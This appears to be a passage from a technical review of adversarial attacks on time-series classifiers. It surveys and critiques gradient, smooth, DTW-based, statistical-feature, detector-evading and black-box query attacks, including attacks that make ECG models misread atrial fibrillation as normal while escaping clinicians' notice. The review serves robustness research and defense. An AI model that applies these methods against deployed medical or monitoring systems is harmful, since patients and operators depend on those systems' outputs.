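Ismail Fawaz and colleagues varied the perturbation budget ε on the FordA dataset. BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero as ε grew, while FGSM stopped fooling the network at larger values. They explained that FGSM changes every point by the full ε, whether or not a change of that size helps, while BIM changes the points a little at a time.

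A larger budget cannot make the best attack weaker, because every perturbation allowed at ε = 0.1 is also allowed at ε = 0.5. It can make FGSM weaker, however, because FGSM has to use the whole budget and relies on a gradient computed at the original series. Suppose a network recognises a class by the size of the jump between two neighbouring measurements, regardless of its direction, and the jump is 0.2. FGSM moves the two measurements towards each other. At ε = 0.1, each moves by 0.1 and the jump disappears. At ε = 0.3, they pass each other and end up 0.4 apart, so the evidence for the original class is stronger than before the attack. BIM reverses direction once the measurements have crossed, because the gradient changes sign, so it stays near the point where the jump is smallest. A network trained on engine noise may well respond to the strength of an oscillation in this way, but nobody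 has checked whether this happens on FordA.

The near-zero accuracy under BIM is slightly puzzling, because flipping every prediction on FordA would have corrected the 8.2% of series that were originally misclassified. Either some of those series stayed wrong under the attack or this test used the true labels.

In an evaluation that uses only FGSM, a network can appear robust because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Plotting accuracy against ε helps detect this problem. If accuracy levels off or recovers as ε grows, the attack is too weak to measure the network's robustness.

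### Five attacks on 71 datasets

In 2022, Tariq and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, running FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and the momentum iterative method on 71 UCR datasets, and released the results with their code. The momentum method is a version of BIM that adds a running average of earlier gradients to each new one, which helps it keep moving when the gradient changes direction between steps.

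The UCR tests supplemented their main study of anomaly detectors, which flag unusual readings from machines, a task close to binary classification. On data from computer servers, one detector had an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies the detector finds. With ε = 0.1 on standardised data, FGSM reduced the score to 0.803 and PGD reduced it to 0.665.

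Another target was a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute used to monitor a satellite. Both attacks made it report every input as an anomaly. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, and the system was offline while they looked for a defence.

Tariq and colleagues found attacks with an L∞ limit more effective than those with L1 or L2 limits, and suggested that L1 and L2 attacks are harder to optimise. Carlini-Wagner, the most elaborate of the five attacks, may therefore not always be the strongest in practice.

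### Recurrent networks

In the ResNet, every measurement reaches the output through the same few layers. A recurrent network instead passes everything through its running summary of the series, a list of numbers called the hidden state, hₜ. In the simplest version,

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

where W and U are weights and the classifier uses only the final state h_T. A change to xₜ can affect the answer only by altering hₜ, then hₜ₊₁, and so on to the end of the series. By the chain rule, the gradient for xₜ is a product with one factor for each of these updates:

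∂J/∂xₜ = (∂J/∂h_T) · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁) · … · (∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · (∂hₜ/∂xₜ)

Such products easily become tiny or enormous. In a series of 144 steps, 143 updates separate the first state from the last. If each update shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about three ten-millionths of it is left at the first measurement, while growth of a tenth per update enlarges it more than 800,000-fold. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) has gates that let part of the state pass through almost unchanged, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

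FGSM and BIM use only the sign of the gradient, so they move the first measurement as far as the last, even if the first has almost no influence on the classifier's output. Changing an early measurement also alters every later hidden state, so the gradients for later measurements may already be wrong by the time the attack applies them. BIM recomputes the gradients at each step, but it still moves all the measurements together and may push them back and forth.

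The doubtful PowerCons result in *GENADA* looks like a failure of this kind. On these series of 144 time steps, the ten-step iterative attack changed only 11.3% of the LSTM's predictions, while a single FGSM step changed 36.1%. The iterative attack could have used any perturbation that FGSM found, so an effective search should have changed at least 36.1%.

The iterative attack did better than the single-step attack against LSTMs trained on GunPoint (82.0% against 53.3%) and Strawberry (87.3% against 82.4%), so the failure is not universal. No one has shown that the long chain of gradients caused the result on PowerCons. Random restarts and smaller steps could test this with little compute, provided the attacker keeps the best perturbation found instead of the last one.

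### Transformers and pretrained models

Transformers have a more direct route from each measurement to the output. PatchTST, for instance, cuts the series into short patches and compares them all with one another, so information from an early patch does not have to pass through every later one. In *GENADA*, the iterative attack changed more of PatchTST's predictions than the single-step FGSM did on all three datasets: 67.4% versus 38.2% on PowerCons, 96.9% versus 87.6% on GunPoint, and 89.3% versus 62.9% on Strawberry.

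The perturbation budgets were three to four times that of the 2019 experiment, so these tests cannot show whether transformers are easier or harder to fool than the earlier ResNet. On the Strawberry dataset, the iterative attack was also weaker than a network trained to generate perturbations in one pass, which changed 95.1% of PatchTST's predictions.

Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, added S4, a state-space model, to the list of targets. Like a recurrent network, S4 carries a state forward in time, but it can run as a convolution. They applied iterative FGSM and PGD to S4, PatchTST, a recurrent network and a convolutional network on six UCR datasets. They were mainly concerned that standard attacks leave traces that a person or a simple detector can spot.

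Pretrained models learn general features from a large amount of data before being applied to a particular task. Much of the recent work on attacking them concerns forecasting. For example, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* that small perturbations could reverse the trends predicted by six such models.

Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, tested three encoders on all 128 UCR datasets with ε = 0.1. The encoders, which convert a series into a list of features, were trained without class labels. A support vector machine, which separates classes by as wide a margin as possible, then predicted the class from those features. The encoder TS2Vec appeared highly robust, losing at most about 8% of its accuracy on average under any attack. Kroll attributed this to its training method, which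 compares features of the same moment at several time scales.

There are good reasons to doubt that TS2Vec is so robust. Standard software for support vector machines does not supply gradients, so an attacker has to reconstruct the last stage or replace it with something differentiable. If the replacement has a different decision boundary, the attack will push series in the wrong direction. BIM was also the weakest attack on TS-TCC, another of the encoders. It did less damage than a single FGSM step or perturbations computed on a different model, which suggests that the gradients were unreliable. The TS2V classifier that Li and colleagues attacked is based on the TS2Vec encoder, and SWAP changed 65.1% of its predictions.

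## Perturbations that respect the shape of a time series

The attacks described so far limit either the largest change to any measurement or the L2 norm of the perturbation. Neither depends on the order of the changes. If an attacker alternately raises and lowers successive measurements of a smooth heart trace by 0.1, a person would quickly spot the resulting sawtooth in a plot. Raising the whole trace by 0.1 gives a perturbation with the same norms, but hardly anyone would notice it. BIM often produces sawtooths because it pushes many measurements to the upper or lower limit of the perturbation budget. Small changes are also harder to hide in a curve than in a photograph. Gu and colleagues compare altering one measurement of a series to altering a whole row of pixels.

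Norms also exaggerate changes in timing. Take a short series with a single peak, X = [0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0]. If the recording had started one step earlier, the peak would appear one step later, giving [0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0]. Four measurements change by 1, so the Euclidean distance is √4 = 2. Each change is 1.4 standard deviations of X, which is 14 times the usual budget of 0.1 standard deviations.

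DTW can match one measurement with several in the other series, as long as the matches stay in order. Here it matches the second zero of X with both the second and the third zero of the shifted series, and each part of the peak with its shifted copy. The values in every matched pair are equal, so the DTW distance is zero. The table compares four changes to X, using squared differences for both distances.

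| Changed series | Squared Euclidean distance | DTW distance |
|---|---|---|
| Peak one step later: [0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0] | 4 | 0 |
| Peak half as high: [0, 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0] | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Top of the peak three times as long: [0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0] | 4 | 0 |
| Sawtooth of ±0.1 added | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Halving the peak is a smaller change in Euclidean distance than delaying it by one step, although a peak's height is usually more informative than when the recording began. Under DTW, the delay is the smaller change, but DTW also treats a much longer peak as identical to the original and does not prevent jagged perturbations. Researchers have therefore tried several other limits on perturbations, each better suited to some kinds of data than others.

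### Smooth perturbations

Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022) proposed a smoother attack in *Smooth Perturbations for Time Series Adversarial Attacks* and tested it more fully in *Time series adversarial attacks* (2023). It searches for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ · D(f(X), f(X + r)) + α‖r‖₂ + λ(|r₁ − r₂| + |r₂ − r₃| + … + |r_T₋₁ − r_T|)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's outputs before and after the attack, so the first term rewards a change in the output. The second term penalises the size of the perturbation, and the third penalises every change in r from one step to the next. For a sawtooth of ±0.1 over eight steps, the sum in the third term is 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, while for a constant offset it is zero. The full version is the Smooth Gradient Method (SGM), and the version without the third term is the Gradient Method (GM). Both start from a random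 r and use gradient descent, with each weight set to 1. The objective sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation.

To compare the results, Pialla and colleagues needed a measure of smoothness, which they adapted from software for drawing curves:

s(X) = [sum of (xₜ₋₁ − 2xₜ + xₜ₊₁)²] / (T − 1)

Each term measures how sharply the series bends at step t. A straight line scores zero, and every interior point of a ±0.1 sawtooth contributes 0.4² = 0.16.

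They attacked InceptionTime on all 128 UCR datasets. SGM changed about as many predictions as BIM, and its perturbations had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. SGM also produced the smoothest series on average, and BIM the roughest. But GM had a higher success rate than SGM on almost every dataset, and on Beef and Car, SGM succeeded less often as λ increased. Spikes and sawtooths evidently help to fool the network, so an attacker who avoids them succeeds less often.

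The visual evidence is limited to one Beef spectrum, which the researchers plotted under each attack. They judged that only SGM's perturbation was invisible to the naked eye, although it had the largest L2 norm. This example shows how poorly the norm predicts visibility, but the only judges were the people who designed the attack.

They also trained an FCN to tell original series from perturbed ones. Its accuracy was 62.0% for BIM, 55.7% for Carlini-Wagner and 54.5% for SGM, compared with 50% for guessing. This order supports their claim that smoother perturbations are harder to detect. But the low figure for BIM suggests that the detector was weak. Sokerin and colleagues cite an earlier method that recognised FGSM and BIM examples from UCR datasets with up to 97% accuracy.

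RTD, a collection of 20,000 digits that people wrote in the air, makes it easiest to judge whether an attack preserves the true class. SGM changed 82.9% of the network's predictions, yet the digits look unchanged in the examples that Pialla and colleagues plotted. For data that people cannot read, Pialla and colleagues used the predictions of a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW as a stand-in for the true class. On 18 named datasets, including Ham, Wine and Yoga, this classifier gave most series the same class before and after the attack. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because attacks can fool nearest-neighbour classifiers too.

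On three other datasets (EOGVerticalSignal, GunPointOldVersusYoung and MelbournePedestrian), the same classifier put every perturbed series into a single class. The researchers concluded that the attack had changed the true classes. But a small perturbation is unlikely to turn every class into the same one. More likely, the series had moved so far from the training data that the same class was nearest to all of them. In either case, the perturbed series are not valid adversarial examples.

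Pialla and colleagues then tried adversarial training as a defence. They attacked each training set once, added the perturbed series to the originals and trained InceptionTime on both. SGM's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and stayed the same on the other six. On 72 datasets, the attack no longer changed any predictions.

This is much weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. SGM weighs the change in the network's output against the size and roughness of the perturbation. If training makes the output less sensitive, SGM may produce a perturbation too small to change the prediction, even though a larger one within the usual budget of 0.1 would succeed. Lowering α and λ or running BIM against the retrained networks would test this. The researchers' explanation is that SGM's examples lie so close to the originals that a slightly more robust network can withstand them. If so,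 the defence may fail against larger or more jagged perturbations.

### A test with clinicians

Clinicians can judge whether a perturbed heart trace looks real and whether the perturbation changes the diagnosis. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) asked clinicians to judge both in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*. *Nature Medicine* published the work in 2020 as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*.

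They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition run by PhysioNet, a public archive of medical recordings. The data were 8,528 traces from a single electrode lead, each 9 to about 60 seconds long. The network classified them as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), other rhythms or noise. It was 88% accurate on the 10% of the data kept for testing.

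Ordinary PGD added square waves that no heart would produce. Smoothing a finished perturbation removes them but also removes much of its effect. For example, a three-point moving average shrinks a sawtooth of ±0.1 to ±0.033. Han and colleagues therefore built the smoothing into the attack:

X′ = X + (θ ∗ K₁ + θ ∗ K₂ + … + θ ∗ K₅) / 5

Here ∗ is a convolution, and K₁ to K₅ are bell-shaped filters between 5 and 19 steps wide. The attack runs PGD on θ instead of on the trace, so each gradient accounts for the smoothing. It starts from the result of 20 ordinary PGD steps, then takes 40 steps on θ. Since each filter computes a weighted average, keeping θ within ±ε also keeps the smoothed perturbation within ±ε. The perturbation is therefore both smooth and within the usual L∞ limit, which SGM does not guarantee.

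After the attack, the network gave a different diagnosis for 74% of the test traces it had classified correctly. For traces with atrial fibrillation, the target class was always "normal", a misdiagnosis that could leave a patient at greater risk of a stroke.

Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, compared 250 attacked traces with the originals. On average, they judged 246.5 of the pairs to be in the same class. They then tried to pick out the attacked trace in 100 pairs for each method. They identified 95% of the PGD examples but only 62% of the smooth ones, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In practice, a clinician would not have the original trace for comparison and would probably notice even fewer attacked traces. The panel was small, but its judgments are much better evidence that the attacks preserve the true class than a plot or a nearest-neighbour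 classifier can provide.

To test whether such examples are isolated, Han and colleagues also added random noise to one adversarial trace 1,000 times and smoothed the results. The network misclassified all 1,000 versions, as well as traces made by joining the left half of one version to the right half of another. For 87.6% of the test traces they had successfully attacked, adding noise still left adversarial examples, so a little extra sensor noise would not reliably undo the attack. Getting the perturbation into the trace is a bigger obstacle. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) reports that the researchers think an attacker would need direct access to the data, which is unlikely with a real device.

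The least visible kind of perturbation depends on the series. Instead of smoothing the perturbation, the shapelet attack of Gu and colleagues keeps only its higher frequencies, which they consider harder to see. At similar success rates, their perturbations were about 17.4% smaller in L2 norm than those of competing attacks. But a sawtooth and a constant offset can have the same L2 norm, so this figure does not show that high frequencies are harder to see. Both groups are probably right about different data, because fast jitter is hard to see in a noisy recording but stands out on a smooth spectrum.

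### Limiting the distance after alignment

Smooth attacks still compare the original and perturbed series step by step, so a large change in timing counts as a large perturbation. *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain* (Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa, 2022) introduced DTW-AR, an attack that replaces the norm with dynamic time warping (DTW).

The DTW distance between series X and Z comes from a table with one row per step of X and one column per step of Z. Each entry adds the difference between two measurements to the cheapest way of getting there:

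Cᵢ,ⱼ = d(Xᵢ, Zⱼ) + min(Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ, Cᵢ,ⱼ₋₁, Cᵢ₋₁,ⱼ₋₁)

The last entry is the DTW distance, and the cells that lead to it form the alignment path. A path along the diagonal matches each step in one series with the same step in the other, so summing the squared differences along it gives the squared Euclidean distance.

Using this directly in an attack is slow. A series of 500 steps needs 250,000 table entries, and the attack has to fill the table again at each of perhaps 1,000 gradient steps. DTW-AR instead picks a random path P at the start and keeps it throughout. It then minimises

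L_label + α₁ · dist_P(X, X′) − α₂ · dist_diagonal(X, X′)

L_label is the score term of the Carlini-Wagner attack, adapted so that a chosen target class must lead by a set margin. The second term adds up the differences between matched measurements along P. DTW uses the path that minimizes this sum, so the distance along P is never smaller than the DTW distance. Computing the distance along P takes time proportional to T, compared with T² for DTW. In the peak example, one possible P matches the original with a copy shifted one step later, so the attack can delay the peak without any penalty from this term. Other paths permit other distortions, so the attacker can create many different adversarial examples from one series.

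The last term rewards Euclidean distance from the original, which steers the search towards examples that ordinary attacks cannot reach. Belkhouja and colleagues exclude paths that stray too far from the diagonal, because such paths match one measurement with a long stretch of the other series and visibly distort it.

Their case against norms rests partly on WISDM, a set of movement recordings. Some series from different classes were no more than 2 apart in L2 distance, but FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to succeed on more than 70% of series. A perturbation that large could in principle move a series into another class, though this does not show that FGSM or PGD did so. The researchers also plotted simulated data from synthetic_control and found that the classes formed tighter groups under DTW than under Euclidean distance.

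Their main theorem weakens their argument here, because it proves that every series within a squared Euclidean distance δ of the original is also within a DTW distance δ, while the reverse is false. Switching to DTW therefore gives an ideal attacker more series to choose from. But if the Euclidean limit admits series whose true class has changed, the DTW limit with the same δ admits them too, along with others. DTW can protect the true class only if δ is smaller, and choosing it requires some knowledge of how much a series can be warped before its class changes.

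A limit on dynamic time warping (DTW) distance can allow harmful changes to heart traces. Han and colleagues note that people read these traces by coarse features, such as the interval between beats. In atrial fibrillation those intervals are irregular. An attack could make them regular by stretching some and compressing others, which would barely increase the DTW distance from the original trace but would erase the evidence for the diagnosis. DTW is a much more sensible limit for data where speed does not matter, such as a gesture that people make at different paces.

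Belkhouja and colleagues present results on five multivariate datasets: AtrialFibrillation, Epilepsy, ERing, Heartbeat and RacketSports. With access to the network's gradients, DTW-AR made the network assign the target class to every series. A perfect score is easier to reach because the algorithm penalises the distance but does not cap it at a fixed δ. The examples also fooled many networks trained on adversarial examples from FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner, more often when the attack included the reward for Euclidean distance. Training on examples inside one limit evidently leaves a network vulnerable to changes outside it.

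The researchers also trained networks on DTW-AR examples. Clean accuracy on Heartbeat rose from 70% to 75%, while training with each norm-based attack lowered clean accuracy on at least one dataset. The retrained networks correctly classified nearly all the FGSM and PGD examples in the test, but these were examples that had fooled the original network. An attacker with access to the retrained network would compute new ones, so the true robust accuracy could be considerably lower.

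### Limiting statistical features

Another option is to ignore individual measurements and limit the change in summary statistics. Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, call their version TSA-STAT. It requires that each chosen feature Sᵢ, such as the mean or standard deviation of a channel, change by no more than a limit εᵢ:

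|Sᵢ(X′) − Sᵢ(X)| ≤ εᵢ

The attack transforms the series with a polynomial, usually of degree 1 or 2. For degree 2,

x′ₜ = a₀,ₜ + a₁,ₜ · xₜ + a₂,ₜ · xₜ²

with separate coefficients for each time step. Gradient descent adjusts the coefficients to minimise the sum of two losses, one for missing the target class and one for changing the features.

Belkhouja and Doppa prove that polynomial transformations can produce adversarial examples that adding a fixed perturbation cannot. This matters for universal attacks, which apply one transformation to many series, because a polynomial can change each series according to its values. Polynomials have no such advantage on a single series, because the output always equals the original plus some perturbation.

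TSA-STAT's features were chosen from nine candidates by how well the optimisation converged. The final sets contain the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square and either the skewness, which measures the asymmetry of the values, or the kurtosis, which measures the weight of their extremes. The root mean square is redundant, since its square equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation. More importantly, none of these features depends on the order of the measurements. Synthetic_control, one of the nine datasets in the experiments, has separate classes for rising and falling trends. Reversing a rising series gives a falling one with exactly the same features, so TSA-STAT's limits would allow a change from one class to the other.

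The attack need not go that far. In plots of two movement datasets, HAPT and WISDM, its examples were mostly at least as close to the originals as PGD's. Training on them raised clean accuracy in some cases, from 90% to 97% for one network on synthetic_control and from 83% to 96% for another on ChlorineConcentration. Wrongly labelled training series would normally lower accuracy, so most of the examples probably kept their class, but the limits on the features did not guarantee this.

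On HAPT and WISDM, the attack reached its target class at least 70% of the time in most tests, including some against networks trained on other attacks. It succeeded less often on ChlorineConcentration and synthetic_control. An LSTM also assigned the target class to 89% of the CBF examples computed on a convolutional network, but to only 5.7% of the CharacterTrajectories examples.

Belkhouja and Doppa also offer a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the prediction. Their method makes thousands of noisy copies of a series, some with noise that averages zero and some with noise that has a constant offset in each channel. If the network's most common answer is the same for both kinds, they compute a bound δ from p₁ and p₂, the shares of the two most common answers among the copies with an offset:

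δ² = max over α of (2 / (αS)) · (−ln(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M))

M = [½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α))]^(1/(1−α))

S is the sum of the entries in the noise's covariance matrix, and α is the order of the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the two noise distributions are similar enough, adding the offset cannot change the most common answer.

The researchers state that the network must then give the same prediction for any series whose channel means are within δ of the original's. This does not follow, because the proof covers noise with an offset, not every change that barely alters the mean. Every series in a z-normalised dataset has a mean of zero, so their statement would imply that the network gives all of them the same label.

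The formula for δ also appears wrong. For one channel with noise of variance v and an offset μ, the Rényi divergence is αμ²/(2v), but the proof uses αμ²v/2. With a variance of 0.1, this makes the bound ten times too large. The published figures, such as a bound of at least 1 for about 28% of WISDM test series, are therefore not guarantees. A proof of this kind could still cover constant offsets, such as from a badly calibrated sensor, but only for a classifier that votes over noisy copies of its input.

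### Hiding from a trained detector

Instead of defining a natural-looking series with a formula, Sokerin and colleagues trained a second network, the detector, to separate original series from attacked ones. They started with strong perturbations, which are easy to detect. Whenever the detector was more than 90% accurate, they made the perturbations 20% weaker and continued training, typically for five to eight rounds. They then froze the detector and changed the objective of iterative FGSM to

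L_target − α · log D(X)

L_target is the classifier's loss, and D(X) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the series has been attacked. Each step therefore moves the series towards one that the classifier gets wrong and the detector labels "original". A second version combines the two terms with a harmonic mean, which is low if either term is low and needs no weight α.

The table gives averages over their six UCR datasets and four architectures. Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score under attack, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's F1 score, so higher is better for the attacker.

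| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| SGM | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| With detector, weighted sum | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| With detector, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

The harmonic version lost only 0.042 in efficiency and more than tripled concealability. It also beat SGM on both measures, so fooling a detector reduces efficiency less than making the whole perturbation smooth. However, the comparison favours the new attack because the researchers used the same detector to guide it and to score it. They also reported each attack's best result across the settings they tried, which included 24 combinations of step size and α for the weighted sum but only four step sizes for plain iterative FGSM.

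A high concealability score does not necessarily mean that the series looks natural. The detector is a neural network and the attack follows its gradient, so the result may be an adversarial example for both the classifier and the detector. Training a new detector on the finished examples would help settle this. A defender who knows about the attack could also train one.

The detector also does little to ensure that an altered series keeps its true class, because it learns to recognise traces of tampering, not whether the label still fits. The published attack has no overall limit on the perturbation, so with a step size of 0.03, 40 steps could move a measurement by up to 1.2, or 12 times the usual budget. An altered series could therefore look genuine but belong to the other class, and the classifier would then be right to change its answer.

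The method worked with PGD and iterative FGSM, but poorly with SimBA, an attack that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Sokerin and colleagues suggest that these random changes leave no consistent pattern for the detector to learn, so it can neither recognise the attack reliably nor help hide it.

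## Attacks without access to the model's gradients

A company can keep its classifier on its own server and return only predictions, so that outsiders cannot compute its gradients. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can still compute perturbations on a different network or on a trained copy of the classifier, or use the classifier's predictions to find which changes to the input help cause a misclassification.

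### Transfer between networks

The simplest of these attacks requires no queries to the target model. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues perturbed test series using their ResNet, then gave them to an FCN trained on the same data, so the attack did need the training set. Across the 85 UCR datasets, the FCN's accuracy fell by 38.2% on average with FGSM and by 42.8% with BIM. If these are percentage points, like the falls in the ResNet's own accuracy, FGSM kept 88% of its effect and BIM about three quarters. BIM's extra steps apparently fit the perturbation partly to details of the ResNet that the FCN does not share.

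Adversarial examples transfer between two networks when the networks' gradients point in similar directions. An FGSM step computed on the target network moves every measurement in the direction that raises the loss, but a step computed on another network moves some measurements the wrong way. If the measurements that move the right way account for a share a of the summed absolute entries of the target's gradient, the loss rises by 2a − 1 times as much as it would with a step computed on the target. At a = 0.75, half of the effect remains, and at a = 0.55, a tenth remains.

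According to *GENADA*, the attacker's network should have the same training set as the target and, ideally, a similar architecture and settings. The ResNet and the FCN come close to this. Both were trained on the same series, so they could learn the same fragile features, and both use filters of lengths 8, 5 and 3, batch normalisation and global average pooling.

Transfer to recurrent networks is much weaker. In *TSFool*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) gave the ResNet's BIM examples to LSTMs on ten UCR datasets and reported an average success rate of 19.54%. This rate overstates the transfer, because it seems to include series that the LSTMs already misclassified. On GunPoint, for example, their most successful standard attack scored 93.33%, which equals the clean accuracy and is therefore the error rate that flipping every prediction would produce. On the six datasets where the perturbed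 and original test sets were the same size, the perturbations raised the LSTM's error rate by at most 3.3 percentage points, and on one of them the error rate fell.

### Training a copy of the target

Karim and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no training data, only unlabelled series of the same kind, for which they used half of each UCR test set. Their black-box attack has three stages:

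1. Query the target once for each series and record the predicted class.
2. Train a small convolutional network, the student, to give the same answers.
3. Train a generator, a second network that turns a series into an adversarial example for the student. Its inputs are the series and the gradient of the student's probability for a chosen class.

The generator minimises

β · L_x + L_y

where L_x measures the change to the series and L_y measures how far the student's output is from a desired output. To get the desired output, the method replaces the chosen class's probability with 1.5 times the highest probability and rescales the list to sum to 1. If the student outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the attacker wants the second class, the desired output is 0.38, 0.57 and 0.05. The other classes keep their order, which allows a smaller perturbation than demanding certainty.

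The student model also allows attacks on a nearest-neighbour classifier with DTW, which has no gradient. Karim and colleagues compared this label-only attack with one that also used the classifier's distances to the training series. The two attacks did not differ significantly in the number of adversarial examples they found across 42 datasets (p = 0.19), so hiding the distances gave no clear protection.

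They report that all 42 datasets were vulnerable, but the attacks often found few adversarial examples. Against the FCN, the label-only attack found 41 among about 514 ItalyPowerDemand series and 4 among 50 ECG200 heart traces. On Trace, three of the four combinations of attack and classifier produced none for the first target class tried and between one and nine for another. The perturbations were also large, with a mean squared size of 0.080 on ItalyPowerDemand and 0.138 on ECG200. A limit of 0.1 per time step would allow a mean squared size of at most 0.01.

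It is unclear whether the FCN or the nearest-neighbour classifier better resisted the label-only attack, because Karim and colleagues write in one place that the attack found more adversarial examples for the FCN and in another that it found the fewest for the FCN. The generator worked on the other half of each test set without retraining. The attack therefore needed one query per series in the attacker's collection, or about 514 for ItalyPowerDemand, and none for series attacked later.

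*Adversarial Attacks on Multivariate Time Series* (Harford, Karim and Darabi, 2020) extended the method to series with several channels. The attack again needed only one predicted class per series, and it found adversarial examples for both an FCN and a nearest-neighbour classifier on all 18 datasets.

Attacks built on a substitute model work poorly when the substitute is a poor copy of the target. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, tried such attacks on UWave, a dataset of eight hand gestures. Each attack had to make the classifier predict a chosen gesture, which is harder than causing any error. The attacks succeeded on 33.0% of series against a convolutional network but only 2.3% against a recurrent one.

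### Searching with queries

If the target returns probabilities, an attacker can estimate its gradient by raising one measurement slightly and observing how much the loss changes. A UWave series has 315 steps and three channels, so one full gradient takes 945 such queries. Methods such as SPSA and AutoZOOM save queries by changing every measurement at once in random directions, but the change in loss then combines the effects of all the measurements. Suppose the true gradient is [3, 1]. A small step along [1, −1] changes the loss at a rate of 2, which gives the estimate [2, −2], and the second entry has the wrong sign. Averaging over many directions reduces the error, but the extra queries cancel the savings.

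Non-convexity cannot be the whole explanation for this problem, because the linear function 3x₁ + x₂ gives the same wrong estimate as the non-convex function Ding and colleagues use to illustrate it. They blame non-convexity for these methods' poor results on recurrent networks.

The BlackTreeS attack first searches for the time steps that most affect the model's output. It divides the series into a few large regions, shifts each one slightly and measures the change in the output. It keeps the 20 most influential regions, divides each into four, and repeats this until only single steps remain. Then it estimates the gradient for those steps one measurement at a time and changes only them. By the published formula, the search takes roughly 330 queries per round on UWave, and the gradient estimates add 60, so five rounds would take about 2,000 queries per series. The attacker needs the output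 probabilities but no training data.

With ε = 0.3, BlackTreeS made the classifier predict the chosen gesture for 57.5% of series on average across five networks, compared with 52.3% for AutoZOOM. Its success rate ranged from 100% against a convolutional network to 26.1% against a recurrent one. Choosing the time steps at random reduced BlackTreeS's average to 27.5%. The test set has only 88 series, so the improvement over AutoZOOM on an LSTM, from 19.3% to 27.3%, amounts to seven series.

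BlackTreeS's larger gain was in avoiding detection. An autoencoder, a network used here to flag series it cannot reconstruct well, caught 14.3% of the BlackTreeS examples and 91.8% of AutoZOOM's. This fits the design of BlackTreeS, which leaves most of the series unchanged.

PGD succeeded on only 41.6% of series, even though it had access to the gradients. A well-tuned white-box attack should succeed at least as often as one that has to estimate the same gradients, so this PGD attack was probably weak. BlackTreeS may also have been able to change the series more, since its published algorithm clips each update instead of the total change.

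Liu and Luo (2024), in *Score-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Using Simulated Annealing Classification*, search for adversarial examples without estimating gradients. Their attack first moves every measurement up or down by ε at random. It then repeatedly redraws the signs of these shifts in one stretch of the series and keeps any change that narrows the correct class's lead. Occasionally it also accepts a change that widens the lead, which helps it escape local optima.

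On OSU Leaf, a dataset of leaf outlines, the attack fooled InceptionTime on 40.27% of series with ε = 0.05. Successful attacks took a median of 187 queries and a mean of 429. On two other datasets with ε = 0.15, nearly every attack succeeded, and more than half of the successes took four queries or fewer. After so few queries, the perturbation is still mostly random noise, so the network was fragile even without a sophisticated search.

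Liu and Luo also propose a defence that slightly distorts the reported probabilities to mislead the search without changing the predicted class. It stopped 91.24% of the otherwise successful attacks on OSU Leaf at the smallest budget, but few at ε = 0.15 on the two easier datasets. It should not hinder the surrogate attack of Karim and colleagues, because that attack uses only the predicted class.

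Some query attacks also need only the predicted class. HopSkipJump searches along the decision boundary for a misclassified series close to the original. When Wang and colleagues ran it on LSTMs, its success rate equalled the clean accuracy on four of six two-class datasets, so it probably flipped every prediction on those four. HopSkipJump took an average of 12.3 seconds per series, compared with 0.13 seconds for PGD. Shen, Yao and colleagues adapted an existing black-box attack to multivariate series, with self-adjusting steps to use fewer queries.

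### Starting from the network's own mistakes

Wang and colleagues designed TSFool to attack recurrent networks. The attack starts from series that the network already misclassifies, but it first builds a simpler model of the network, a weighted automaton. The automaton has a limited number of states and a table of transition probabilities for each narrow range of input values. To classify a series, the automaton multiplies the tables for successive measurements.

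TSFool then looks for series that the automaton classifies correctly but the network misclassifies. For each one, it finds the closest series of the same class that the network classifies correctly. The network's prediction changes somewhere between the two. TSFool blends the correctly classified series with the misclassified one until the blend almost reaches that point, then adds a little noise to cross it. Since both series belong to the same class, the blend probably does too.

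TSFool's automaton requires the network's output after every time step. If the network accepts shortened series, the attacker can get these outputs by querying it with the first step, then the first two steps, and so on. This would take about 25,000 queries for the 1,029 ItalyPowerDemand test series, which have 24 steps each. If the input length is fixed, the attacker must read the hidden states, which requires white-box access. TSFool also needs the true labels to identify the network's mistakes.

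On the ten UCR datasets, TSFool's average success rate was 87.76%, compared with 83.53% for the best of nine other attacks. Part of this lead comes from its choice of starting series. When the other attacks started from the same series, the best of them reached 84.29%. The number of examples also overstates the number of distinct blends, because TSFool makes many noisy versions of each one. It generated a multiple of 20 examples on every dataset, so its 100% success rate on the 80 GunPoint examples may come from only four pairs of series.

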